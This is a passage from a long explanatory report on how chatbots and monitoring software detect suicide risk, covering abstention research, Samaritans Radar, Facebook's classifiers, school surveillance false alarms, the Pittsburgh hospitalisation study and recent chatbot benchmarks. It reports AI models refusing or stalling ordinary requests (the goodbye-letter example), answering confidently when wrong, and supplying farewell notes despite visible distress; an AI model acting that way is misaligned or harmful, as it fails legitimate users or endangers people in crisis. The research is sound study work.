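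### When language models don't know the answer

Language models can also decline to answer, which researchers call *abstention*. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no known answer, left out essential information or rested on a false premise. The models often answered anyway. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average.

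In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues partly blame hallucinations on how developers score models. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right, which is Chow's rule with d = 0.1.

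Better abstention would make chatbots more reliable, but it wouldn't determine when a company should hand over a conversation. A model abstains because its answer may be wrong, whereas a handover depends on the state of the person asking. If a user who plans to die on Friday asks for a note to go with a record collection, a chatbot can confidently write a good one. Uncertainty about who will win an election in ten years, on the other hand, doesn't mean the user needs a counsellor.

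The two decisions also need different levels of certainty. A model that estimates a 95% chance that a user is safe would pass most confidence tests, but the remaining 5% chance of danger is five times the 1% threshold in the earlier example. The company therefore needs a separate estimate of danger. Abstaining would also be a poor response to danger, because refusing to write the note leaves the user alone with the plan without bringing in anyone else.

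## Scanning posts and school accounts for self-harm, and the cost of false alarms

Charities, social networks and schools were scanning people's writing for signs of danger years before chatbot companies did. Their software flags a tweet, a post or a school essay, and a human usually decides what happens next. Some alerts ended with a teacher closing a file, and others with a child in a jail cell or a psychiatric hospital. These cases give a better idea of C, the harm a false alarm does, than hospital records can.

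### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched a free Twitter tool called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone who signed up received an email when someone they followed tweeted certain keywords or phrases. The email linked to the tweet and to advice on offering support. Samaritans (2014) presented the tool as a second chance for friends to see worrying tweets they might have missed.

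Samaritans Radar scanned the tweets of people who had not signed up. A petition, *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), put their number at more than 900,000 by the second day and objected that most of the scanning happened without their knowledge or consent. Critics also objected to who received the alerts. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* pointed out that a person's Twitter followers are not necessarily friends and may not wish them well. A bully could sign up and learn when a target was at their lowest. Even a correct alert would then do harm, so B, the good done in a true case, would be negative and better detection would only help the bully.

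Samaritans first let Twitter users block Radar from monitoring their tweets, but this was not enough, and the charity suspended the tool on 7 November, nine days after its launch. The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll* reports that the charity cited serious concerns from people with mental health conditions and apologised for any distress. It closed Radar permanently in March 2015. ChatGPT's scheme avoids much of this problem because users choose their own contact.

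### How Facebook scored posts

Facebook sent flagged posts to its own staff instead. It had long relied on friends and relatives to report worrying posts, but many were reported too late or not at all. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), it announced it was extending automatic detection to countries outside the European Union.

Facebook's engineers explained the method in *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018). They began with keywords, which also picked up students joking that homework made them want to kill themselves. They then trained a classifier on posts that friends and relatives had reported, using the company's reviewers' decisions as the correct answers. It breaks a post into short chunks of text and gives each a weight, which is high if the chunk appears much more often in posts that reviewers judged suicidal than in other posts. A second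 classifier scores the comments under the post in the same way.

A *random forest*, which averages the results of many decision trees, then combines both scores with details such as the time of day and the day of the week. Facebook later added neural networks and trained one of them on comments from posts that reviewers had escalated for possible in-person help. Friends tended to write "Tell me where you are" when someone was in imminent danger, and things like "Call anytime" in less urgent cases.

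Comments help separate jokes from real threats, but they also make the score depend on whether friends have noticed. If two people wrote the same words, the one whose friends did not reply would probably get a lower score, even though that person may need help more. A chatbot company has no comments to use.

Facebook sent a post to a reviewer if its score was "sufficiently high". The engineers gave no figure for this threshold. They wanted few false alarms, so that reviewers could reach people quickly, but they also combined several classifiers to find as many true cases as possible. Raising the threshold helps with the first aim and hurts the second. Facebook eased this conflict by using AI to rank the reports, so that reviewers saw the most urgent first. With a ranked queue, a lower threshold adds work at the bottom and delays the most urgent cases less. *Ethics and artificial intelligence*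 (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018) discusses how the team balanced competing values in its product decisions.

The score estimates whether a reviewer would say a post expresses suicidal thoughts, because Facebook trained it on reviewers' labels rather than on later suicide attempts or deaths.

Reviewers could have Facebook show the person sources of support the next time they logged in. If the danger seemed imminent, reviewers could contact local emergency services, who might visit the person for a "wellness check". In WHYY's *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, Facebook's head of safety said there were about 100 such cases in the first month. Facebook (2018) reported a total of more than 1,000 by that September. The New York Times (2018) reported that some police officials and mental health experts credited Facebook with helping officers find and stop people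 who were clearly about to harm themselves.

Those accounts make it likely that the programme saved some lives, but the totals are little help in judging how often. Facebook could report 1,000 wellness checks whether 500 of those people were in danger or only 20. An outsider would also need to know what happened during and after the visits, and how many suicides followed posts that scored below the threshold. According to Techinge's *Facebook has started suicide prevention* (2017), the company would not explain in much detail how the tool worked or say whether it would share its findings widely with researchers.

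### Alerts from school accounts

Thousands of US school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to monitor what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Gaggle can search emails, documents and calendar entries. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says trained staff check flagged material for false positives before the company alerts a school. A lawsuit by students in Lawrence, Kansas, alleges that Gaggle outsources this work to contractors.

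For *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation, Lurye (2025) obtained records of what the Lawrence district did with its alerts. Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, so the positive predictive value (PPV) was a little over a third. More than 200 were false alarms caused by homework. The PPV was far higher than that of any of the hospital models for suicide, but Gaggle's task was easier, because an alert counted as correct if officials saw any issue at all. If Gaggle's staff had already removed the obvious mistakes, the software's own PPV must have been lower.

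Monitoring software flagged one student who was editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health". In a photography class, the software detected nudity in students' photos and automatically deleted them from the students' accounts. Only students with backups on their own devices could show that it was wrong. Automatically deleting flagged files makes false alarms harder to find because it removes the evidence, and a district that relied on its own files might have counted these as correct.

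Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if they all came from the same ten months, they would probably make up only a few percent of the alerts. The software could still be worthwhile if most false alarms take up a few minutes of a counsellor's time. A school board member defended it as being for "the greater good".

Alert rates vary enormously between districts. In Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of students were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year, and about one in four at the district's arts school, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, 2025). In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts in four years, or about one a year for every 800 students. Most of the gap must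 come from the software's settings and from which alerts each district counts, since children in Vancouver are surely not 80 times as likely to be in danger.

But Polk County's alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a Florida law that lets the authorities impose a mental health evaluation on someone who may be dangerous. Officers gave these figures at school board meetings but did not say how many of the 72 children had needed to be hospitalised.

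In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl's classmates teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let her parents talk to her until the next day. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation. Tennessee had recently passed a law requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence to the police, which leaves staff little room to consider the context and filter out false alarms.

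Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had misused the product, which is meant to catch problems before they become a police matter. Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, said its software helps understaffed schools spot early signs of bullying, self-harm and violence. Companies in this industry claim to have saved thousands of students' lives. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites the Associated Press's finding that no independent research has confirmed that the products work.

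The vendors also keep their false-alarm rates private, so outsiders depend on districts that record and release them. Signegy's *Kansas School Swapped AI Surveillance Tools to Escape a Lawsuit* (2026), an anonymous blog post, reports that a judge had to order the Lawrence district to release records about Gaggle and the product that replaced it.

### What a false alarm does to the person

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the human does next. In the mildest case, a staff member reads something private and takes no action. The student may never find out, but the alert leaves a file behind. According to *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, reporters who asked Vancouver's schools for records received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. Anyone with the link could read them without a password. Monitoring can also discourage people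 from writing at all. Student journalists in Lawrence persuaded the district to exempt their files by arguing that monitoring would deter critical reporting on the administration.

A conversation with a counsellor is a little more intrusive, though not everyone thinks it does harm. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, said that even a false alarm is a chance to meet a student and build a relationship. If that is typical, C is close to zero at this step and a very low threshold makes sense. The principal of the arts school called in a student over a mildly violent short story. The student was glad that staff were being careful but thought it was a bit much.

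Telling a parent or friend is riskier because the harm depends on who they are. The Knight Institute cites a report that school monitoring has exposed details of students' sexuality against their wishes. A parent could react badly to such an alert, and an alert could endanger a child who was writing about that parent's violence.

A police visit can save someone who has already taken an overdose, but it can also end in arrest or injury. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019) lists violent confrontations with police among the risks of automated suicide alerts, along with needless confinement and worse mental health. Dan Reidenberg, a suicide prevention specialist who has advised Facebook, told the Daily Dot that worries about false positives and first responders' behaviour are valid. Reidenberg still defended the programme because it can reach people whose posts nobody would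 otherwise have noticed.

If a doctor or the police detain someone because of a false alarm, that person can lose their freedom, their job and their trust in anyone who offers help. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children who go through an involuntary examination remember it as traumatic and damaging.

One flag can lead to several of these steps, so its cost includes the later ones. Suppose a needless reading does 1 unit of harm, a needless call to a parent 20, a police visit 200 and a detention 1,000. Of all false flags, 20% reach a parent, 2% the police and 0.5% end in detention. The average harm per false flag is then

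1 + (0.20 × 20) + (0.02 × 200) + (0.005 × 1,000) = 14

These numbers are invented, but they show how a company could badly underestimate C by counting only the reading. They also show that the company can often reduce C more by taking the later steps less often than by flagging less. If reviewers halved the needless police visits and detentions, the average would fall from 14 to 9.5 with the same number of flags.

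People may also learn to hide what they are thinking. According to Techyes' *Schools are using AI to monitor students on provided laptops*, a Vancouver counsellor told the Associated Press that Gaggle is good for catching suicide and self-harm risks, but that students look for workarounds once it catches them. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) quotes a similar written warning by Dainius Pūras, then the UN's expert on the right to health, that involuntary treatment has made many people afraid to seek help from mental health services. Neither remark shows how often this happens.

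Even a modest effect would matter. If a system flags 90% of dangerous conversations, but a fifth of the people in danger stop writing about it because they fear the police, it finds only 72% of them. Those who stop writing also lose whatever comfort or advice the conversation would have given them. Crisis lines run the same risk when they send police to callers without their consent. C does not include this harm, because C covers only people with false alarms and the harm falls on everyone who has heard what a flag can lead to.

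### Borderline patients in Pittsburgh

Involuntary hospitalisation is the most drastic of these responses, and its effects are hard to measure. A meta-analysis cited in *Beyond risk* put the suicide rate in the three months after psychiatric discharge at about 100 times the global average. Hospitals admit people in crisis, so this doesn't prove that they do harm. Comparing admitted patients with those sent home is also misleading, since doctors try to admit the ones in more danger.

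Emanuel and colleagues avoided this problem by using disagreements between doctors. They studied Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, where an emergency doctor can have someone held for up to five days if the doctor thinks mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others. A court can extend the stay. When doctors finish with one patient, they take the most urgent case on the list, so which doctor on duty evaluates a patient is largely a matter of chance. The study covers 16,630 adults under 65 whom doctors evaluated for the first time between 2014 and 2023. Doctors hospitalised 78% of them, but the rate ranged from about 64% for lenient doctors to 93% for strict ones.

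Suppose a lenient doctor and a strict doctor each see 1,000 similar patients, and the strict doctor would hospitalise everyone the lenient one would. The lenient doctor hospitalises 640 and the strict one 930. In each group, then, both doctors would hospitalise the same 640 patients and send the same 70 home. They would treat only the other 290 differently, so any difference in outcomes between the groups should come from those patients. If three more of the strict doctor's patients die than of the lenient doctor's, hospitalisation raised the risk of death among the 290 by 3/290, or about 1 percentage point. Each patient saw only one doctor, so nobody can identify the 290, but the calculation still gives the average effect on them.

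Emanuel and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 424 doctors. For each patient, they measured how often the doctor hospitalised other patients, compared with other doctors at the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day. A doctor whose rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a patient's chance of hospitalisation by 8.3 percentage points. Dividing a doctor's effect on later outcomes by the effect on hospitalisation gives the effect of hospitalisation on borderline patients, meaning those whom some doctors in the county would have hospitalised and others would not. Up to 43% of the patients were borderline.

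The table gives their outcomes three months after the evaluation, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | If sent home | If hospitalised | Increase, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 (0.4 to 4.8) |
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) |

Hospitalisation nearly doubled both dangers it is supposed to prevent. A likely reason is that it disrupted people's lives without improving their treatment. Patients whose cases were borderline earned about $1,100 less in the following quarter if doctors hospitalised them, although earnings records were available for fewer than half of the sample. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, the share who used one within a month rose by about 1.5 percentage points, though this result could more easily be due to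 chance. Emanuel and colleagues found no sign that hospitalisation led patients to get more outpatient care or fill more of their prescriptions.

They also tested the effect of the evaluation itself. When a relative or friend requests one, a county official decides whether to approve it. If the official approves, the police take the person to hospital. Some officials approved 73% of requests and others 95%. Comparing their cases gives a rough test of sending the police to someone's door, and showed no significant effect on deaths or violent crime charges. The estimates leaned towards harm but were too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

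### How far to trust the result

The writer Freddie deBoer, who credits a psychiatric hospitalisation with saving his life, called for the study's retraction. In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, he argues that the hospitalised patients did worse because they were sicker to begin with. Serious mental illness was more common among them, but the study compares patients who saw strict doctors with patients who saw lenient ones, not hospitalised patients with the rest. Patients' recorded characteristics did not predict which kind of doctor they saw. Pim Welle, one of the three researchers, makes the same reply in Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*.

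DeBoer also objects to the method's assumption that doctors affect patients only by deciding whether to hospitalise them, and this objection is harder to answer. Emanuel and colleagues note that a different team treats patients on the ward, which helps to justify the assumption for those who are admitted but not for those who go home. If lenient doctors are also better at calming people or arranging outpatient care, their patients would do better for reasons unrelated to avoiding the hospital.

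deBoer also points out that deaths were rare, and the result for deaths is indeed fragile. When Emanuel and colleagues counted every suicide and overdose, whether or not the person had first been charged with a crime, the increase was 0.7 points, with an interval from about −0.1 to 1.5. Two other ways of doing the calculation also gave smaller increases that could be chance. The increase in violent crime charges held up better. It is therefore not certain that hospitalisation caused deaths among these patients, but it is unlikely to have prevented many.

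The result may not apply in places where doctors hospitalise fewer people, since their borderline patients are probably in more danger. Two years before the study period, a man with a history of involuntary hospitalisation shot nine people, two of them fatally, at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. Emanuel and colleagues think this made doctors more cautious. MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) also describes how risk aversion and fear of liability influence doctors' decisions. A doctor who releases someone who then kills may face a lawsuit, but few people will blame a doctor if a hospitalised patient loses a job. A chatbot company has the same incentive to set its threshold too low, because its missed cases make the news more often than its false alarms.

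Other research suggests that hospitalisation helps some patients and harms others. *Estimated average treatment effect of psychiatric hospitalization*, which used records of US veterans, found that hospitalisation was associated with fewer later suicide attempts among people who had attempted suicide within the past day, but not, on average, among those with suicidal thoughts alone or an attempt two to seven days earlier. Hospitalisation appeared to raise the risk of an attempt for 24% of patients and lower it for 28%. The researchers estimated that choosing patients by their expected benefit could reduce attempts by 16% and hospitalisations by 13%. These estimates depend on adjusting for recorded differences between patients, so they are less reliable than the comparison between doctors.

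A shortage of psychiatric beds may also lead to deaths. Berge, Gerle and Lindström (2026), in *Psychiatric inpatient bed capacity and suicide mortality in Sweden*, estimate that restoring Sweden's 2015 bed capacity would prevent about 83 suicides a year, if the association is causal. This is compatible with the Pittsburgh result, since psychiatric beds also serve people who want treatment and people in obvious danger.

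### The people a lower threshold adds

The choice of threshold should depend on what happens to borderline patients, because they are the people a lower threshold adds. The average benefit across all patients can hide what happens to them. Suppose a county hospitalises 600 people in obvious danger and this lowers their risk of death by 2 percentage points, preventing 12 deaths. It then lowers the threshold and hospitalises 200 borderline patients, whose risk rises by 1 percentage point, the increase in the Pittsburgh study, causing two deaths. Hospitalisation has still prevented ten deaths across all 800 patients, but that is two fewer than if the county had left the threshold alone.

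The formula for p* assumes that B and C are the same for everyone. In the earlier example of lowering a threshold, the newly flagged patients were less likely to be true cases. The Pittsburgh study raises the possibility that the response also helps people near the threshold less, or harms them more. Someone with a job, a home and ambiguous symptoms may have more to lose and less to gain from a week in hospital than someone who has just attempted suicide.

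If a chatbot company lowered its threshold for calling the police, most of the additional calls would be about ambiguous cases, like the user giving away a record collection. The company would also have no control over what happened after the call. In Allegheny County, police officers can take a person to hospital for an evaluation without asking a county official, and doctors hospitalised about two-thirds of the people whom police referred. For many users in such a county, a call that the company might see as a request to check on someone could lead to several days of detention.

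A company could use the Pittsburgh method to find out whether its handovers help. If flagged conversations go to whichever reviewer is free, some users will by chance get a reviewer who readily calls for help, and others will get one who rarely does. Comparing what later happens to the two groups would show how handover affects users in borderline cases. The company would need a very large number of cases and a way to track later suicide attempts, hospital stays and deaths. Allegheny County could track these outcomes because it links its court, hospital and death records.

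## Testing whether chatbots recognise a crisis

Reviewers can help users only if the system notices they are in danger. Researchers test this mostly with *vignettes*, invented cases in which a scripted or simulated user describes a problem and a chatbot replies. They decide in advance how much danger the user in each case is in.

### Plain statements of suicidal thoughts

*Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, 2025) tested 29 chatbots with a fixed series of messages adapted from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, each signalling more danger than the last. None of the chatbots met all the criteria for an adequate response, which included giving emergency contact details. Under looser criteria, 15 gave a marginal response and 14 an inadequate one. The most common error was a wrong emergency number.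 Pichowicz told Science in Poland that many apps listed American numbers if the user gave no location, and that only slightly more than half gave the right number once the user had named a country. A chatbot that gives a wrong number may still have recognised the danger, so the study measures the quality of the response more than detection.

Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 2025. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025), they asked each chatbot 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 responses. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. ChatGPT and Claude answered the very low-risk questions directly, and McBain told the Harvard Gazette that no chatbot answered the very high-risk ones. Between these extremes,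 the chatbots did not become steadily more cautious as the risk rose. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes the same weakness at intermediate levels in several families of models. Refusing a question keeps dangerous information from the user, but it doesn't show that the chatbot assessed whether that user was in danger.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts and ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. A banner linking to 988, the US crisis line, appeared in responses to only four of the 14 vignettes, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

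For a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 versions that described only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal blood test results. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who had one. Lowering the threshold for showing the banner would probably not have fixed this, because a threshold that was too high would have suppressed the banner in the milder cases first, and the banner did not follow severity.

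The written answers were more consistent than the banner. With or without the blood tests, ChatGPT Health told this patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the physicians who set the standard considered acceptable. The banner and the written answer therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms, so a company that tests only one can't assume the other works.

### What newer models have changed

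Most leading models now recognise a danger when the user describes it fully. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave chatbots 112 psychiatric cases, mostly in March 2026. Each case was one long message with every relevant fact, and the chatbot chose one of four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. In 415 emergency trials, the chatbots chose too low a level 23 times (5.5%), and each time they still advised an assessment within 24–48 hours. In 97% of all 786 errors, the chatbot chose too high a level, so these chatbots in effect applied a low threshold for treating a case as urgent.

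The chatbots also rated their own confidence as high in all 23 emergencies they missed. A system that handed a case to a human only when the chatbot was unsure would not have handed over any of them.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in conversations of up to 20 turns, with another model playing the patient. The 200 cases covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and included some with no risk. On clinical judgement, the models averaged 99.8 out of 100 across all the settings tested, so this part of the test can hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

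For leading models at least, these results supersede the 2025 finding that no chatbot responded adequately to escalating suicidal messages. They don't cover the 29 chatbots in that study, some of which may still run on older models. McBain's finding about intermediate risk has held up better, since the chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' test chose the right level for only 20% of cases that needed an assessment within a week. The newer tests also don't show whether ChatGPT Health's banner now works, because they query the models directly instead of through the consumer app.

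Test scores can also improve because developers have seen the questions. McBain's 30 questions are public, and *Beyond Simulations* reused them to compare four models. Vowels and colleagues keep their test conversations private so that developers can't train models on them.

### One request with four meanings

Suppose a user writes, "Help me write a goodbye letter. I won't be here on Monday." The table lists four people who might send this message, with invented numbers for how often each would send it.

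| Meaning | Sender | Senders per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | An office worker who is changing jobs and wants a mock-tragic farewell | 600 |
| Fiction | A novelist whose character is about to die | 300 |
| Research | A counsellor preparing a training exercise | 80 |
| Disguised request | Someone who plans to die at the weekend | 20 |

The wording of the request alone implies a 2% chance of danger, or 20 people in every 1,000. If the chatbot refuses, it turns away the 980 who have an ordinary task. Suppose it instead asks what the letter is for, and everyone answers truthfully except half of the 20 in danger, who say it is for a story. Then 310 people give that answer, 300 of them truthfully, and the other ten (3.2%) are in danger. The answer raises the chance of danger, even though it sounds reassuring, because it rules out the many people who are only changing jobs.

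Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A model might urge the user to seek support and supply the requested text in the same reply. A company that counts any reply with a helpline number as safe will count these replies as successes.

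### Signs that build up over a conversation

A person in distress may mention over several days that they sleep badly, have stopped eating properly and no longer see friends. Each remark is common among people who are in no danger. Suppose 0.1% of users are in danger, and each remark is three times as likely to come from them as from other users. If the remarks are independent, the probability of danger rises from 0.1% to about 0.3% after the first remark, 0.9% after the second and 2.6% after the third.

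| Remarks so far | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 243 | 20% |

With a threshold of 1%, a system that scores each message separately never acts, because no message raises the probability above 0.3%, while a system that combines messages acts at the third remark. Real signs are not independent, because someone who sleeps badly often eats badly too. Five remarks would therefore raise the probability to less than 20%. The system also needs a limit on how far back it counts remarks. Almost everybody complains of bad sleep at some point in a year, so over that period the complaint hardly distinguishes people in danger from anyone else.

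In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether models combine such signs. They ran the models in June and July and published the results in November 2026, making this the newest of the tests. They wrote an ordinary conversation of 21 user messages about tasks such as cooking and replying to a friend, then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one in every fifth message. Each set of signs had mild, medium and strong versions, making nine scenarios.

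Two mental health support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each scenario. The weakest response they accepted was a gentle suggestion to seek support, and the strongest was to put the user's task aside and deal with the danger first. The table shows how often the chatbot's last reply met their standard, and how often it at least suggested support when the signs were spread out.

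| Model | Met standard, signs together | Met standard, signs spread out | Suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The support workers wanted almost the same response either way, and only one of them lowered the standard, in a single scenario. GPT-5.5 suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, so it usually detected something. It rarely met the standard because the workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. A company could still use a weak reaction like this to flag a conversation, even if the reply is inadequate.

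The grader was a Claude model, but one of the researchers scored 80 replies without knowing how the signs had been presented and agreed closely with it. Bias towards the two Claude models is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 84 percentage points between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Peart and colleagues suggest that the developers' guidelines may explain part of the gap. OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user has asked for, while Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want. The experiment can't test this explanation. The researchers also ran the models without the extra instructions and safety classifiers that consumer apps add, and the scripted user could not answer if a model asked how they were.

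Peart and colleagues describe similar results for suicide risk. Liu and colleagues gave three assistants the same statements in a single prompt and over five turns. The assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases with the single prompt and 50% with the five turns. The single prompt also told the assistants to consider all the statements, which would have helped. In another test, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts and 52% of implicit ones. High scores on explicit statements are therefore a poor guide to how a model handles people who hint. Grin Lord, the chief executive of Mpathic, says in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) that most people show risk through subtle behaviour over time instead of stating it.

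### When clinicians disagree about the right answer

All of these scores compare a chatbot's answers with somebody's opinion of the right answer, and the experts often disagree. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, 50 clinicians rated the urgency of the written cases, and two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. A chatbot that agreed with individual clinicians as often as they agree with one another would also score about 63%, but its other answers would not necessarily be mistakes.

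The rate of missed emergencies also depends on how an emergency is defined. The chatbots missed 5.5% of the cases that the researchers had classed as emergencies in advance, and 8.1% of the cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians had called emergencies.

Combining several opinions makes the standard more stable, but it can also make a program look better than the experts. In *K-Bench*, two clinicians agreed on the severity of suicide risk 65.7% of the time, while the program that graded the conversations agreed with the clinicians' consensus 77.5% of the time. Suppose there are only two possible ratings, and each clinician independently gives the usual one 78% of the time. Two clinicians then agree when both give the usual rating or both give the other one:

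0.78² + 0.22² = 0.66

Each of these clinicians would agree with the consensus about 78% of the time, the same as the program. The real scale had more than two levels, so the comparison is rough, but the program may be no better at judging severity than an ordinary clinician.

Judging a reply can be even harder. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. The psychiatrists' agreement coefficients ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and values below 0.4 usually count as poor. Agreement was worst for replies about suicide and self-harm.

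Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists' ratings differed because of their priorities rather than carelessness. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to cultural context. If one rates a reply 2 out of 5 and another rates it 4, the average of 3 reflects neither view, and a model trained on such averages learns a compromise that no clinician recommended.

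More specific questions seem to help clinicians agree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated simulated conversations with a detailed scoring guide called VERA-MH, and their agreement was 0.77. The two studies used different conversations and scales, so the guide may not explain the whole difference in agreement. A scoring guide also can't settle a disagreement about values. Two clinicians could both think a user has a 5% chance of being in danger and still disagree about calling a relative, because one thinks a needless call is more harmful than the other does. A company could separate these judgements by asking clinicians first how likely the danger is and then what they would do about it.

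### Asking before handing over

A chatbot can respond to a worrying message by asking directly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" before deciding whether to bring in a human. Asking has almost no downside and could make that decision much easier. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of being in danger, and that 60% of people in danger would say yes, compared with 1% of others. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 60 and raises the probability of danger to 55%, which is enough to justify a step with a much higher threshold than asking. A no lowers the probability to 0.8%.

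A no may be less reassuring than that. Of the VA patients who died by suicide, 72% had screened negative on a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. If only 28% of people in danger would say yes to a chatbot, a no would lower the probability from 2% to 1.5%. The system should therefore keep checking for other signs after a no.

Some people worry that asking someone about suicide could put the idea into their head. *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould et al., 2005) tested this with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. About half, chosen at random, were given a survey that included questions about suicide. Two days later, they reported no more distress or suicidal thoughts than the other students. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking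 led to a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. These studies predate today's chatbots, and people may react differently to a question from a machine, especially if the machine keeps repeating it.

Models are worse at asking about risk than at expressing concern. In *K-Bench*, they averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, where scores ranged from 22 to 93. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared a language model with clinicians who interviewed the same simulated patients. The model detected safety concerns more often than the clinicians did, but explored them less than half as often. In most runs, the model changed the subject after the patient disclosed *passive* suicidal thoughts, such as wishing to be dead without planning to act.

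Training a system specifically for psychiatric interviews helps but has not solved the problem. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that practised on simulated patients and nearly doubled its score on a clinical checklist. It still left out at least one critical question in 61% of simulated interviews, though not necessarily one about suicide.

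The death of Sophie Rottenberg shows what can happen when someone tells only a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR report, recounts that her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had told ChatGPT, which she used for recipes and job applications and had instructed to act as her therapist. It replied with sympathy and a list of steps, including seeing a professional and calling 988.

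ChatGPT did not assess how likely Rottenberg was to act on her suicidal thoughts, according to her mother, Laura Reiley. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations, would have asked what the thoughts had been like that day, what had happened just before them, and why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Rottenberg had stated her suicidal thoughts plainly, so recognising them did not require better detection of subtle signs. Reiley thinks that without the chatbot her daughter might have confided in someone and might still be alive, though nobody can know this. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would like a trained person to be able to join such a conversation.

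### A trial in which staff watched the messages

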